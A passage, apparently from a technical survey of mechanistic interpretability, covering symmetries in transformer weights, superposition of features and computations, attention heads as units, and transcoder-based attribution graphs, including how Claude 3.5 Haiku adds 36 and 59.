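Rotary encoding reduces the freedom between queries and keys, because $M$ cancels only if it commutes with the rotation for every distance. Tran and colleagues show that such an $M$ consists of one nonzero complex number for each pair of coordinates, so it can scale and rotate each pair but can't mix different pairs. For a head of width 64, this leaves 64 free numbers out of 4,096. Rotary encoding doesn't affect the freedom between values and outputs, so GPT-2 small with rotary encoding would have 599,040 free numbers inside its heads instead of 1.18 million.

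Sharing keys reduces the freedom further, since all the query heads in a group must use the same $M$. By the combined count in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026), the free parameters between queries and keys fall from 524,288 to 1,024 for a layer with 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads of width 128. The query and key weights of a current model are therefore much less arbitrary than GPT-2's, although each pair of coordinates can still be rotated by any angle without changing the output.

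These freedoms also limit which measurements are meaningful. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) propose that if a measured quantity can change when the weights change but the function doesn't, it is a property of that set of weights and not of the model. The angle between two query vectors fails this test because a suitable $M$ can turn almost any angle into any other. The length of a key fails too. Rotary encoding leaves less freedom, but Yao and colleagues reach the same conclusion. Neither $M$ nor $N$ changes the residual stream, so they give no reason to distrust angles measured there.

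### Axes that the architecture singles out

The neurons of an MLP layer can't be rotated freely in this way. The activation function acts on each number separately, so rotating before it is not the same as rotating after it. For example, ReLU, a simpler relative of GELU, sets negative numbers to zero, so it turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate $(1, -1)$ by 90 degrees, we get $(1, 1)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. The two results differ, so no change to the surrounding weights can compensate for the rotation.

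Interpretability researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis, a set of axes that the architecture singles out. The 3,072 neurons of a GPT-2 layer can still be shuffled along with their weights without changing the output, but each neuron keeps its own row in $W_{\text{in}}$ and column in $W_{\text{out}}$. So it makes sense to ask what neuron 212 responds to, though there may be no simple answer, because a layer can represent overlapping features that no choice of axes separates.

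In trained transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream often hold values far larger than the rest. This would be very unlikely if the coordinate axes were no different from other directions, as the reasoning above suggests. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Nelson Elhage, Robert Lasenby and Chris Olah ruled out layer normalisation and the limited precision of computer arithmetic as causes. Their evidence pointed to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions.

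Rotating a finished network leaves its output unchanged, but training a rotated network with Adam would not give a rotated copy of the same result. The weights that training finds therefore depend somewhat on the choice of axes, and a huge value in one coordinate of the residual stream may be a by-product of the optimiser.

### Singular values: letting the matrix choose the axes

If a head's stored coordinates are arbitrary, a researcher can pick better ones. The singular value decomposition picks them from the matrix itself. It writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces,

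$$W_{OV} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} s_k\, u_k v_k^\top,$$

where the $v_k$ are at right angles to one another, and so are the $u_k$. Each piece measures how far its input points along $v_k$, multiplies that number by the singular value $s_k$, and writes the result along $u_k$. For example,

$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

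The first piece writes the sum of the two inputs to the first coordinate, and the second piece writes their difference to the second coordinate. In general, the original entries don't split up this neatly, and the decomposition has to find the combinations.

The pieces depend only on $W_{OV}$, so $M$ and $N$ have no effect on them, and rotating the stream rotates them with it. The last option in the TransformerLens table uses these pieces to rewrite each head. It sets the new $W_O$ to the vectors $u_k$ and puts the singular values into $W_V$, so a head's 64-number result has the same norm as the vector it adds to the stream. For $W_{QK}$, it splits each singular value evenly between queries and keys. The library's documentation calls the method experimental and says only that some factorisations will "hopefully" be more interpretable than others.

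Ahmad and colleagues tested whether the pieces correspond to separate jobs. They decomposed the enlarged matrices, which include the biases, of attention heads and MLP layers, and gave each piece a gate between 0 and 1. They then trained the gates, but not the network, on one task at a time. The objective rewarded keeping predictions close to the original model's and closing as many gates as possible. In the attention outputs and MLP layers, a piece with a closed gate still operated, but on activations from an altered prompt with a different answer, so later layers still received familiar kinds of input.

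On the "Mary and John" task, only a small share of the pieces mattered. Earlier work calls some heads name movers because they copy the right name to the output. These heads relied on a few strong directions, and a single head contained several overlapping functions. On a task about pronouns, some directions consistently pushed the logits towards "he" or "she", and scaling them up or down changed the prediction in a controlled way.

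This is decent evidence that a whole head is too coarse a unit for some questions, but weaker evidence that singular directions are the right smaller unit. The objective rewards closing gates, so it will return a sparse set of directions whenever one is good enough. Ahmad and colleagues say that some directions remain hard to interpret. The decomposition also makes the directions perpendicular whether or not the network's features are.

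The test proposed by Yao and colleagues shows another problem with including the biases. If the constant input were 10 instead of 1, and every bias were divided by 10, the network would compute the same thing, but the enlarged matrices would have different singular values and different directions. Decomposing $W_{OV}$ without its bias avoids this particular choice.

### The same freedoms used for speed

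Engineers also use these changes of weights. FlashNorm, a 2024 method, folds the gains of RMSNorm into the next matrix, as TransformerLens does, so the more readable weights are also slightly faster to run. Because $\sigma$ is a single number, the program can also divide by it after the matrix product instead of before, which lets it compute $\sigma$ and the product at the same time.

SliceGPT (Ashkboos et al., 2024) rotates the residual stream so that its coordinates run from most to least variable, which doesn't change the model's output. It then deletes the last coordinates from every matrix, so the smaller model only approximates the original. Because the best rotation differs from layer to layer, the method has to add small matrices that convert the stream between layers' axes.

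QuaRot, by many of the same researchers, instead uses rotation to reduce the rounding error from storing numbers in 4 bits, which can represent only 16 values. If one coordinate is 50 times larger than the others, the 16 values have to cover that whole range, and the others all round to zero. A rotation that mixes the coordinates spreads the large value over many of them, which reduces the error. Rounding therefore works best with axes in which no coordinate stands out, whereas someone reading the stream would prefer axes in which a few do.

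*GaugeQuant* (2026) learns rotations of this kind inside the heads. It rotates the values and undoes the rotation in $W_O$, which gives 8,128 angles to choose for a head of width 128. Rotary encoding allows only 64 angles for the queries and keys, and *GaugeQuant* does not learn these, on the grounds that they are too few to help. In an MLP layer, the activation function prevents the program from absorbing the whole rotation into the weights.

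Other work uses the free numbers to remove weights. With a single head as wide as the stream, $W_{QK}$ is no larger than $W_Q$ or $W_K$, so merging the matrices halves the number of attention weights. *Reducing the Transformer Architecture to a Minimum* (Bermeitinger, Hrycej and colleagues, 2024) found that small image classifiers trained with this design performed about as well as those with the standard one.

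Karbevski and Mijoski (2026), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, keep all the heads and remove the query weights instead. The 12 query matrices of a GPT-2 layer stack into one 768-by-768 matrix, which is almost certainly invertible. In a network without normalisation, we can use that matrix as $S$, the change of coordinates for the whole stream. The layer's query matrix then becomes the identity, so its queries are the stream itself, cut into 12 parts. This leaves the output exactly the same, and they point out that it applies to trained models once someone has removed their normalisation.

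A change of coordinates can remove the query weights from only one layer, because all layers share the residual stream and each would need different coordinates. However, Karbevski and Mijoski prove that every layer can work without query weights if the network has no normalisation and either has skip connections only around the attention layers or uses the same weights in every layer. GPT-2 meets none of these conditions.

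They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch with the identity in place of every query matrix, which removed a quarter of the attention weights, or about 8% of all weights outside the embeddings. After adjusting the scaling of the attention scores, their 117-million-parameter model matched a standard one with 124 million and did better than standard models of its size. Using the saved parameters to widen the MLP layers gave the lowest loss of all. The comparison so far covers only models of about this size, and most runs have not been repeated from different random starts.

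## Computations that share neurons and attention heads

Path expansion, folding, and rotating the residual stream all keep the network's original neurons and attention heads, so they can't separate the unrelated things that a single neuron or head responds to. Training can produce this mixing by packing several computations into the same few dimensions.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in a vector space. Superposition occurs when a layer stores or computes more features than it has dimensions.

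### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two numbers with which to store three features, each of them zero or positive. It gives them three directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The stored vector is $h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + x_3 w_3$, where $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. To read feature $i$ back, we take the dot product $w_i \cdot h$ and apply ReLU. Any two directions have a dot product of $-\tfrac12$, so each active feature lowers the readings of the other two by half its strength.

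| Active features, at strength 1 | Stored vector | Dot products | After ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the readout is exact at any strength because ReLU removes the negative numbers. When two are active at strength 1, the readout gives 0.5 for each. If the third is also active at strength 1, the stored vector is the same as when none is active, so no readout could distinguish the two cases.

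How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each is present with probability $p$, independently and at strength 1, packing them has an expected squared error of $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$. Giving two features an axis each and always guessing the average for the third has an error of $p(1-p)$. Packing has the smaller error when $p$ is below one third, and at $p = 0.01$ its error is about 65 times smaller.

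No change of axes separates the three features. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) contrast this with two features in perpendicular directions that have been rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, but rotating back gives each feature its own neuron again. This doesn't work for three features in a plane, because rotation preserves the angles between them and three directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular to one another.

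A description with one coordinate per feature therefore needs three dimensions, where the efficient one needs two. We can write it exactly by multiplying out the storing and reading steps:

$$\text{output} = \text{ReLU}\left( \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{bmatrix} x \right).$$

The entries of $-\tfrac12$ are interference. Deleting them gives a much simpler description, in which each feature passes through unchanged, but it no longer matches the network when two features are active, so an exact description has to include them.

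This trick depends on the ReLU. Shi and colleagues analyze two features stored as $+1$ and $-1$ on a single axis. As the features become rarer, a ReLU readout recovers nearly all of their variance, while the best linear readout never recovers more than half. So a feature may be present even when a linear probe (a linear readout that a researcher fits to activations) does badly.

### What small networks learned

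*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that training can find such arrangements. The paper's networks compressed a list of features $x$ with a matrix $W$ and were trained to reconstruct it as $\text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$. Each feature was usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, and the loss weighted some features more heavily than others.

In one experiment, networks had five dimensions in which to represent 20 features. When the features were always present, the networks represented only the five most important, each in its own direction. As features became rarer, the networks represented more of them, first in pairs with opposite directions and then in other arrangements. Networks without the final ReLU never represented more features than they had dimensions.

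To measure how much room a feature gets, the team divided the squared length of its direction by its total overlap with all the directions, itself included:

$$\frac{w_i \cdot w_i}{\sum_j (u_i \cdot w_j)^2}.$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $u_i$ is the same direction scaled to length 1. For the three directions at 120 degrees, this is $1/(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14)$, or two thirds of a dimension each. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at a few fractions corresponding to regular shapes, including $\tfrac34$ for a tetrahedron, $\tfrac23$ for a triangle, $\tfrac12$ for an opposite pair and $\tfrac25$ for a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues thought this geometry was probably at least partly specific to their toy model.

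Those networks had no neurons in the middle, so their compressed vectors could be rotated freely. When a ReLU was added there, and the network had ten features and five neurons, the features lined up with the neurons. When features were common, each neuron represented one feature. As features became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic, representing several features each, and some networks contained both single-feature and polysemantic neurons.

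The middle ReLU was not useful in that task, so the team tried one that needs it, computing the absolute value of every input. Since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, a separate circuit for each feature takes two neurons per feature. When features were rare and there were too few neurons for separate circuits, the trained networks shared neurons between features. In one mechanism that Shi and colleagues describe, a feature could wrongly raise an unrelated output, but another neuron pushed that output below zero at the same time, and the final ReLU set it to zero.

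Elhage and colleagues conjectured that real networks noisily simulate larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron. If so, the most interpretable description of a network has more units than the network does, and researchers have to estimate it. They can do this with transcoders, for instance, which are wide, sparsely active approximations of MLP layers.

### How many computations fit in a layer

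If only a fixed number of features are active at once, the width a layer needs to store them grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features. Computing new features from them takes a larger network. To find out how much larger, theorists mostly study networks that compute many ANDs at once, each of which should output 1 when two particular features are both present.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows that one layer can compute the AND of every pair of $m$ features, with a small error, using about $m^{2/3}$ neurons. With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs, and $m^{2/3}$ is 100.

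The construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it a bias of $-1$, so that it is active only when at least two of its features are present. A neuron connected to A, B and D responds to A and B together, but also to B and D together, so it can't compute any single AND by itself. The readout for "A and B" therefore averages all the neurons connected to both A and B. If A and B are present, all these neurons output 1. If B and D are present instead, only those also connected to D output 1. When each neuron connects to a tenth of the features, that average is about 0.1, which is easy to distinguish from 1.

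The figure of 100 neurons leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, which can be enormous. For a version of the task in which each input feature has its own axis, Shi and colleagues give a bound that grows as $\log^8 m$. This grows more slowly than any positive power of $m$, but for a million features it is about 25 billion. The results describe how the required network size grows as the number of features becomes very large, and aren't estimates for any real model.

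In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved the first lower bounds on the size of a network that computes in superposition, by counting the different tasks it might have to perform. Suppose one architecture must be able to output 1,000 given ANDs in any order, with the weights alone determining the order. There are $1{,}000!$ orders, so the weights need at least 8,530 bits to specify one. At 8 bits per weight, a square weight matrix would have to be at least 33 by 33.

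Specifying $m'$ ANDs generally takes on the order of $m' \log m'$ bits. A fixed number of $n$-by-$n$ matrices has on the order of $n^2$ weights, so the network needs at least about $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ neurons. Equivalently, $n$ neurons can compute at most about $n^2 / \log n$ features. A version of the bound holds even if the network makes some mistakes. Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to the limit, with about $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons and no errors on sufficiently sparse inputs.

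The bound applies to an architecture that must handle every task in a family. Hänni and colleagues could use fewer neurons than the bound seems to allow because computing all pairs in a fixed order is a single task, with nothing to specify. A language model presumably stores a lot of specific information about which computations to perform, so the bound seems a better guide to it than their result. But nobody knows how closely the model's features resemble lists of ANDs.

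Computing over many layers is harder because small errors build up. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, a post about fitting many small networks into one large one, corrects its predecessor's error calculations for several layers. Hänni and colleagues insert layers that reduce the errors, and argue that a network of width $d$ can then imitate a sparse circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$. Shi and colleagues note that the published argument for this is a proof sketch.

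Some researchers disagree about why this capacity is lower than Adler and Shavit's, which is nearly quadratic. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the higher figure to thresholding, which means rounding each result to 0 or 1 after every stage. Against this kind of explanation, Shi and colleagues argue that a threshold makes any readout with an error below one half exact. They put more weight on differences between the two results in the tasks covered and the way resources are counted.

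### Exact widths for one layer

The bounds so far leave out constant factors. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) work them out for a simpler case in *The Ball and the Box*. They store $m$ features in random directions in a vector of width $d$, with $k$ features active at a time. To compute an AND, a unit adds the readings of its two features and checks whether the sum is above a threshold. Without interference, the sum would be 0, 1 or 2, so 1.5 is the obvious threshold.

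The required width depends on the threshold and on whether success means that the expected number of wrong outputs goes to zero or that the probability of all outputs being right goes to one. The table gives the leading term when $k$ is much smaller than $m$ and, in brackets, the width from the fuller formulas for a million features with ten active.

| | Threshold at 1.5 | Best threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
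| Expected number of errors goes to zero | $16\,k \ln m$ (about 2,580) | $4\,k \ln m$ (about 1,520) |
| All outputs right, almost always | $8\,k \ln m$ (about 2,190) | $2\,k \ln m$ (about 1,370) |

The first criterion is stricter because errors come in bursts. If interference makes the reading of one feature much too high, many of the ANDs that use that feature can come out wrong. This is rare, but it causes so many errors each time that the average number of errors stays high even when nearly every run has none.

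Moving the threshold a little above 1.5 helps because it reduces false alarms among pairs with one active feature, which are far more common than pairs with two.

These widths are small, given that a million features form about 500 billion pairs. But Li and colleagues count only the width of the stored vector, and a separate unit still reads each AND. The result therefore shows how much a narrow residual stream could make available to later layers, but not how few neurons could use it.

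### Whether training finds these circuits

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training finds them. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute over a network that had to apply ReLU to each of 100 rare inputs with only 50 neurons. It did better than a network that handles half the inputs perfectly and ignores the rest. This result looked like evidence of computation in superposition, but a later study found that the set-up had accidentally mixed the inputs into the targets, and that the advantage disappeared when the mixing was removed.

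*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) repeats the task without the mixing. With squared error as the loss, the network again learned half the features and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes much more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. According to Shi and colleagues, each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. Copying one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons moved the output to the second feature, so the network was using the shared code. Its outputs were too small, though, with an average slope of about 0.81 instead of 1.

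Training can therefore produce shared circuits, depending on the loss. Language models are trained on neither of these losses, so we can't infer from the experiment how much of their computation is shared. Trained circuits may also differ from the ones in the proofs. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense circuits in small networks trained to compute all pairwise ANDs, whereas the theoretical constructions are sparse.

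Finding a computed feature with a probe isn't enough to show that the model uses it. Hänni and colleagues showed that sufficiently wide layers with random weights already make every pairwise AND readable, provided the reader knows the weights, so a probe could find such a feature in a trained model even if nothing later in the model uses it.

### Independent factors, shared heads

Attention heads can also share a computation, which weakens the case for explaining a layer one head at a time. This is hard to study in language models because nobody knows the true computation. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a paper at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, avoids the problem by training transformers on artificial sequences generated by several independent hidden factors. For each factor, theory specifies how the model should update its predictions as it processes a sequence.

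*Transformers learn factored representations* found that when the factors are independent, a transformer gives each one its own subspace of the residual stream, at right angles to the others. For five three-state factors, tracking each factor separately takes 10 numbers, while tracking the probabilities of every combination takes 242. When noise or dependencies linked the factors, the models gradually used more dimensions during training.

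The ICML study found that heads need not divide up in the same way, with at least one per factor. Some heads specialised in one factor, some combined with others to handle a single factor, and some contributed to several. The division depended on the process that generated the data, the number of heads and the course of training.

This freedom exists because the task constrains only the sum of the heads' outputs. For example, a layer might need to update two factors, P and Q, using information from two earlier tokens. For P, it must take 0.8 of the information from the first token and 0.2 from the second, and for Q it must do the reverse. A head's "gain" for a factor is how strongly its OV circuit passes that factor on.

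| | Attention to first token | Attention to second token | Gain for P | Gain for Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialised head 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Specialised head 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed head 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 | −1 |
| Mixed head 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −1 | 2 |

The mixed heads give P a weight of $2 \times 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.8$ from the first token and $2 \times 0.4 - 0.6 = 0.2$ from the second, as the specialised heads do. The same holds for Q with the tokens swapped. But neither mixed head has the attention pattern of either factor, and someone looking at only one head would see a weak preference for one token and a puzzling negative gain.

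This doesn't contradict Tran and colleagues' theorem that a layer's outputs nearly always determine its heads. The theorem assumes we know the output for every possible input vector, while a task constrains the output only on the inputs that occur in it.

The ICML study proposes a measure called effective subspace attention, which combines the attention patterns and what the OV circuits pass on into a single number for a subspace. In the example, the natural calculation multiplies each head's attention by its gain for P and adds the results, giving 0.8 and 0.2 for both pairs of heads. The study found that a group of heads could carry out the predicted computation precisely even when their individual patterns were unreadable. However, calculating the measure requires knowing which subspace belongs to which factor, and this is usually unknown in a language model.

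### Superposition among heads

The two-head example has as many heads as factors, so the mixing doesn't reduce the number of heads needed. Two heads with fixed attention patterns can't exactly implement three factors that need unrelated patterns. To handle more patterns than it has heads, the layer has to use the way attention changes from one text to another.

*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a one-layer model whose two attention heads perform a computation together. The information a head copies from a token normally depends only on that token. The model was given a task in which the useful information from one token depended on other tokens that the head wasn't attending to, so no single head could supply it. The two heads solved it with perfect accuracy by interfering with each other. They worked like nested if-else statements, since a head can attend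 to one kind of token when it is present and fall back on another kind when it isn't.

In an earlier toy model, the second attention head canceled the first head's output when that output was wrong. The model's creators thought this was closer to building a complex feature from simple ones than to superposition, because the two heads had clearly separate jobs. Cooperation is harder to distinguish from superposition in heads than in neurons, where we can count features and dimensions.

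One attention head may also recognise more concepts than it has dimensions. In GPT-2, singular value decomposition splits a head's $W_{QK}$ into 64 components. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) points out that if each concept uses only a few components, the head can respond to more than 64 concepts, because different concepts can use different combinations. There are 41,664 ways to choose three components from 64, although many of these combinations overlap and would interfere.

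However, one head can't always support two computations at once. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) considers pairs of tasks such as finding the minimum and the maximum of a list. A single head followed by a linear classifier can easily do either task, but the head can't support both at once unless the dimension of its value vectors or the precision of its numbers grows with the size of the problem.

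Several methods try to find better units than heads. Low-rank sparse attention, for example, trains a replacement layer that has many more heads, each narrower than the originals, and activates only a few at each position. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), methods based on activations have so far struggled with computations spread across heads. The paper's own method instead splits the weights into pieces that usually span several heads.

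### Evidence for heads as units

Many researchers have nevertheless learned a lot by treating heads as units. Tan and colleagues cite work from before GPT-3 that found heads specialising in position, syntax or rare words, and showed that most of the others could be removed with little loss of quality. The "Mary and John" study sorted its 26 heads into seven classes by role, and interventions on individual heads supported this classification.

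Induction is probably the strongest case for treating attention heads as units. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) looked for circuits that copy tokens in Pythia models, using several sets of inputs grouped by frequency. The circuits differed between sets but shared a core of heads, which contained a disproportionate number of previous-token heads. In Pythia-1.4b, the largest model the paper names, the core included all 25 heads with the standard induction pattern. These 25 heads also had stronger K-composition with earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers did, as the 2021 account of induction predicts.

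Finding the same head in many circuits can also mean that the head isn't specific to any of them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B and found that all six shared 17 components, of which 14 were whole MLP layers and three were heads. One head mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to whichever tokens mattered for the task.

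Superposition could explain such overlap, since two tasks might use different features in the same MLP layer. If so, circuits made of individual features should overlap less. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no more task-specific than circuits built from neurons. This is preliminary evidence that some components really do general-purpose work, assuming the autoencoder found the right features.

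A head can also look specialised because researchers examined it on only one kind of text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for inspecting what heads do across the full range of a model's data, as researchers already do with neurons and features.

The ICML study gives three possible explanations for a head that remains unreadable: it may do several jobs, it may do part of a job that it shares with other heads, or the analyst may have divided the layer in the wrong way. The mixed heads in the example fit all three. Each contributes to both factors, the two work together on each factor, and regrouping their outputs by factor makes the computation clear. Ahmad and colleagues found overlapping functions along different singular directions of one head, which also suggests that some confusing heads are collections of simpler parts.

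Retraining a model from different random initial weights is another way to judge how natural a unit is. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* found that heads in the middle layers varied most between runs, while the residual stream was comparatively stable. In deeper layers, the unstable heads tended to matter more than others in the same layer. Weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, made heads considerably more consistent. One head's work in one run may therefore be divided differently among heads in another, even if both models put similar information into the residual stream.

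## Larger, sparser networks that are easier to read

In the toy examples of superposition, we knew the features in advance and could write an exact description with a separate unit for each. We don't know a language model's features in advance, so researchers train a larger network to find them. This network approximates part of the language model using units that are mostly inactive, so a reader has to think about only a few at a time. The match is inexact, so the larger network isn't an equivalent description of the part it replaces.

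### Transcoders

A transcoder imitates a single MLP layer. It takes the same input $x$ as the layer and has one very wide hidden layer of its own:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The entries of $z$ are the transcoder's features. Row $i$ of the encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines which inputs activate feature $i$, and column $i$ of the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the vector that the feature adds to the output. An ordinary MLP layer has the same form. A transcoder differs in having many more hidden units and in what it is trained to minimise:

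$$\left\| \hat{y} - \text{MLP}(x) \right\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The first term measures how far the transcoder's output is from the real layer's output. The second is a sparsity penalty that grows with the total activation. It makes training favour using few features for each output. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

The penalty causes some error even when the transcoder has found the right feature. Suppose the correct output is a vector of length 1, and one feature, with activation $z$, writes exactly in that direction. The loss is $(1 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the activation is 0.9 and the output is 10% too short.

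Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on language models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters and compared them with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). SAEs have a similar structure but are trained to reproduce the vector they read instead of the next layer's output. The transcoders did at least as well as the SAEs on sparsity, accuracy and how easily people could interpret the features.

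Transcoders are also more convenient for tracing circuits. SAEs can show which features are present before and after an MLP layer, but the computation between them still runs through all the layer's neurons. With transcoders, the contribution of feature $i$ to the input of a feature $j$ in a later layer, through the residual stream, is

$$z_i(x) \left( w_{\text{enc},j} \cdot w_{\text{dec},i} \right).$$

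The first factor depends on the text. The second, a virtual weight like those in the 2021 work, is the same for every text.

### Replacing every MLP layer

Several consecutive MLP layers often strengthen the same feature, and separate transcoders then have to learn it several times. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read the stream at one layer but can write to the outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones. If $a^{\ell}$ is the list of feature activations at layer $\ell$, the imitation of that layer's MLP output is

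$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

For GPT-2 small, this takes 12 encoders and 78 decoders. With 10,000 features per layer, the encoders would have 92 million weights and the decoders 599 million. Together, they would have about 12 times as many weights as the MLP layers they approximate.

A cross-layer transcoder makes graphs shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a path through seven features, all about Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder reduced that path to features in layer 1.

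Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |

Replacing all of the original model's MLP layers with these imitations produces a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the largest replacement model's top next-token prediction matched the original's in half of the tests, which included only cases where the original's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%. Agreement is presumably higher on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens. Even so, small errors accumulate from layer to layer, and the replacement model is a poor substitute for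 the original.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore study each prompt with a local replacement model, the frozen and corrected version described earlier. Its error terms add back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer and position. Like the remainder in a jet expansion, they make the equation exact without explaining anything. In an attribution graph, an error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph can't be used to trace what caused the error.

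How often this happens depends on the transcoder. In one pair of graphs for the same prompt, the input tokens accounted for 61% of the influence on the output with a cross-layer transcoder and 37% with separate transcoders. The rest came from error nodes.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test of attribution graphs because researchers can check a feature on every possible problem. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", and it answered 95. The attribution graph for this prompt shows that Haiku reached the answer along several parallel paths.

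On one path, features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of final digits, which promotes sums ending in 5. Other paths work with approximate sizes, combining features for numbers near 36 and near 59 into a feature for sums near 92. A sum near 92 and a final digit of 5 give 95.

The feature for the pair "6 and 9" is a necessary intermediate step, because a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. If $s(m, n)$ is the input that a feature receives for $m + n$, then

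$$s(1, 4) + s(2, 3) = s(1, 3) + s(2, 4).$$

A feature that is active for $1 + 4$ and $2 + 3$ must therefore also be active for $1 + 3$ or $2 + 4$, so no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. The model first has to detect particular pairs, as in a lookup table.

The researchers tested the graph by reversing features, setting them to the negative of their usual activation. When they reversed the features for a final 6, Haiku confidently answered 98. The answer was still about the right size, but it ended in 8, the last digit of $9 + 9$. Reversing the features for a final 9 gave 91, but the same reasoning predicts 92. The experiments support separate paths for final digit and size, but the graph doesn't predict every number.

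People can also misread features. The team first looked at ordinary text in which the features were active, and mistook a feature that detects the pair "6 and 9" for one that detects sums ending in 5. Plotting the features' responses to all 10,000 addition problems with numbers up to 99 revealed the mistake. Most areas of language have no complete list of problems to check against.

### Why a head attends where it does

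Frozen attention patterns leave out much of what matters on some prompts. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph shows only that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally".

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap using the QK circuit. They write the stream at each position as a sum of features plus a remainder, which holds the bias and the SAE's error. Let the features have directions $v_a$, with strengths $f_a$ at the attending position and $g_a$ at the attended one. The attention score is then

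$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{a,b} f_a\, g_b \left( v_a^\top W_{QK}\, v_b \right) + \text{terms with a remainder}.$$

Each term in the sum measures how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, so researchers sort the terms by size and read the largest.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that copied the name responded to a general preference for names and to a more specific match for names of aunts and uncles. When the team removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys at "Sally", Haiku predicted common names for aunts instead. With "Aunt Mary Sue", the heads also matched the current "Mary" with a feature that marks a token as coming after "Mary". Induction in a commercial model therefore combines the token matching of the 2021 models with matching by meaning.

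Researchers also need to know which heads carried the information shown by an edge in the graph. This is hard with transcoders because two features several layers apart can be connected by a huge number of chains of heads. Kamath and colleagues therefore train SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between adjacent layers. The attention part of an edge from feature $s$ at position $j$ to feature $t$ at position $i$ is then a sum over the heads of one layer:

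$$\sum_h f_s\, f_t \left( v_t^\top W_{OV}^h\, v_s \right) A^h_{ij}.$$

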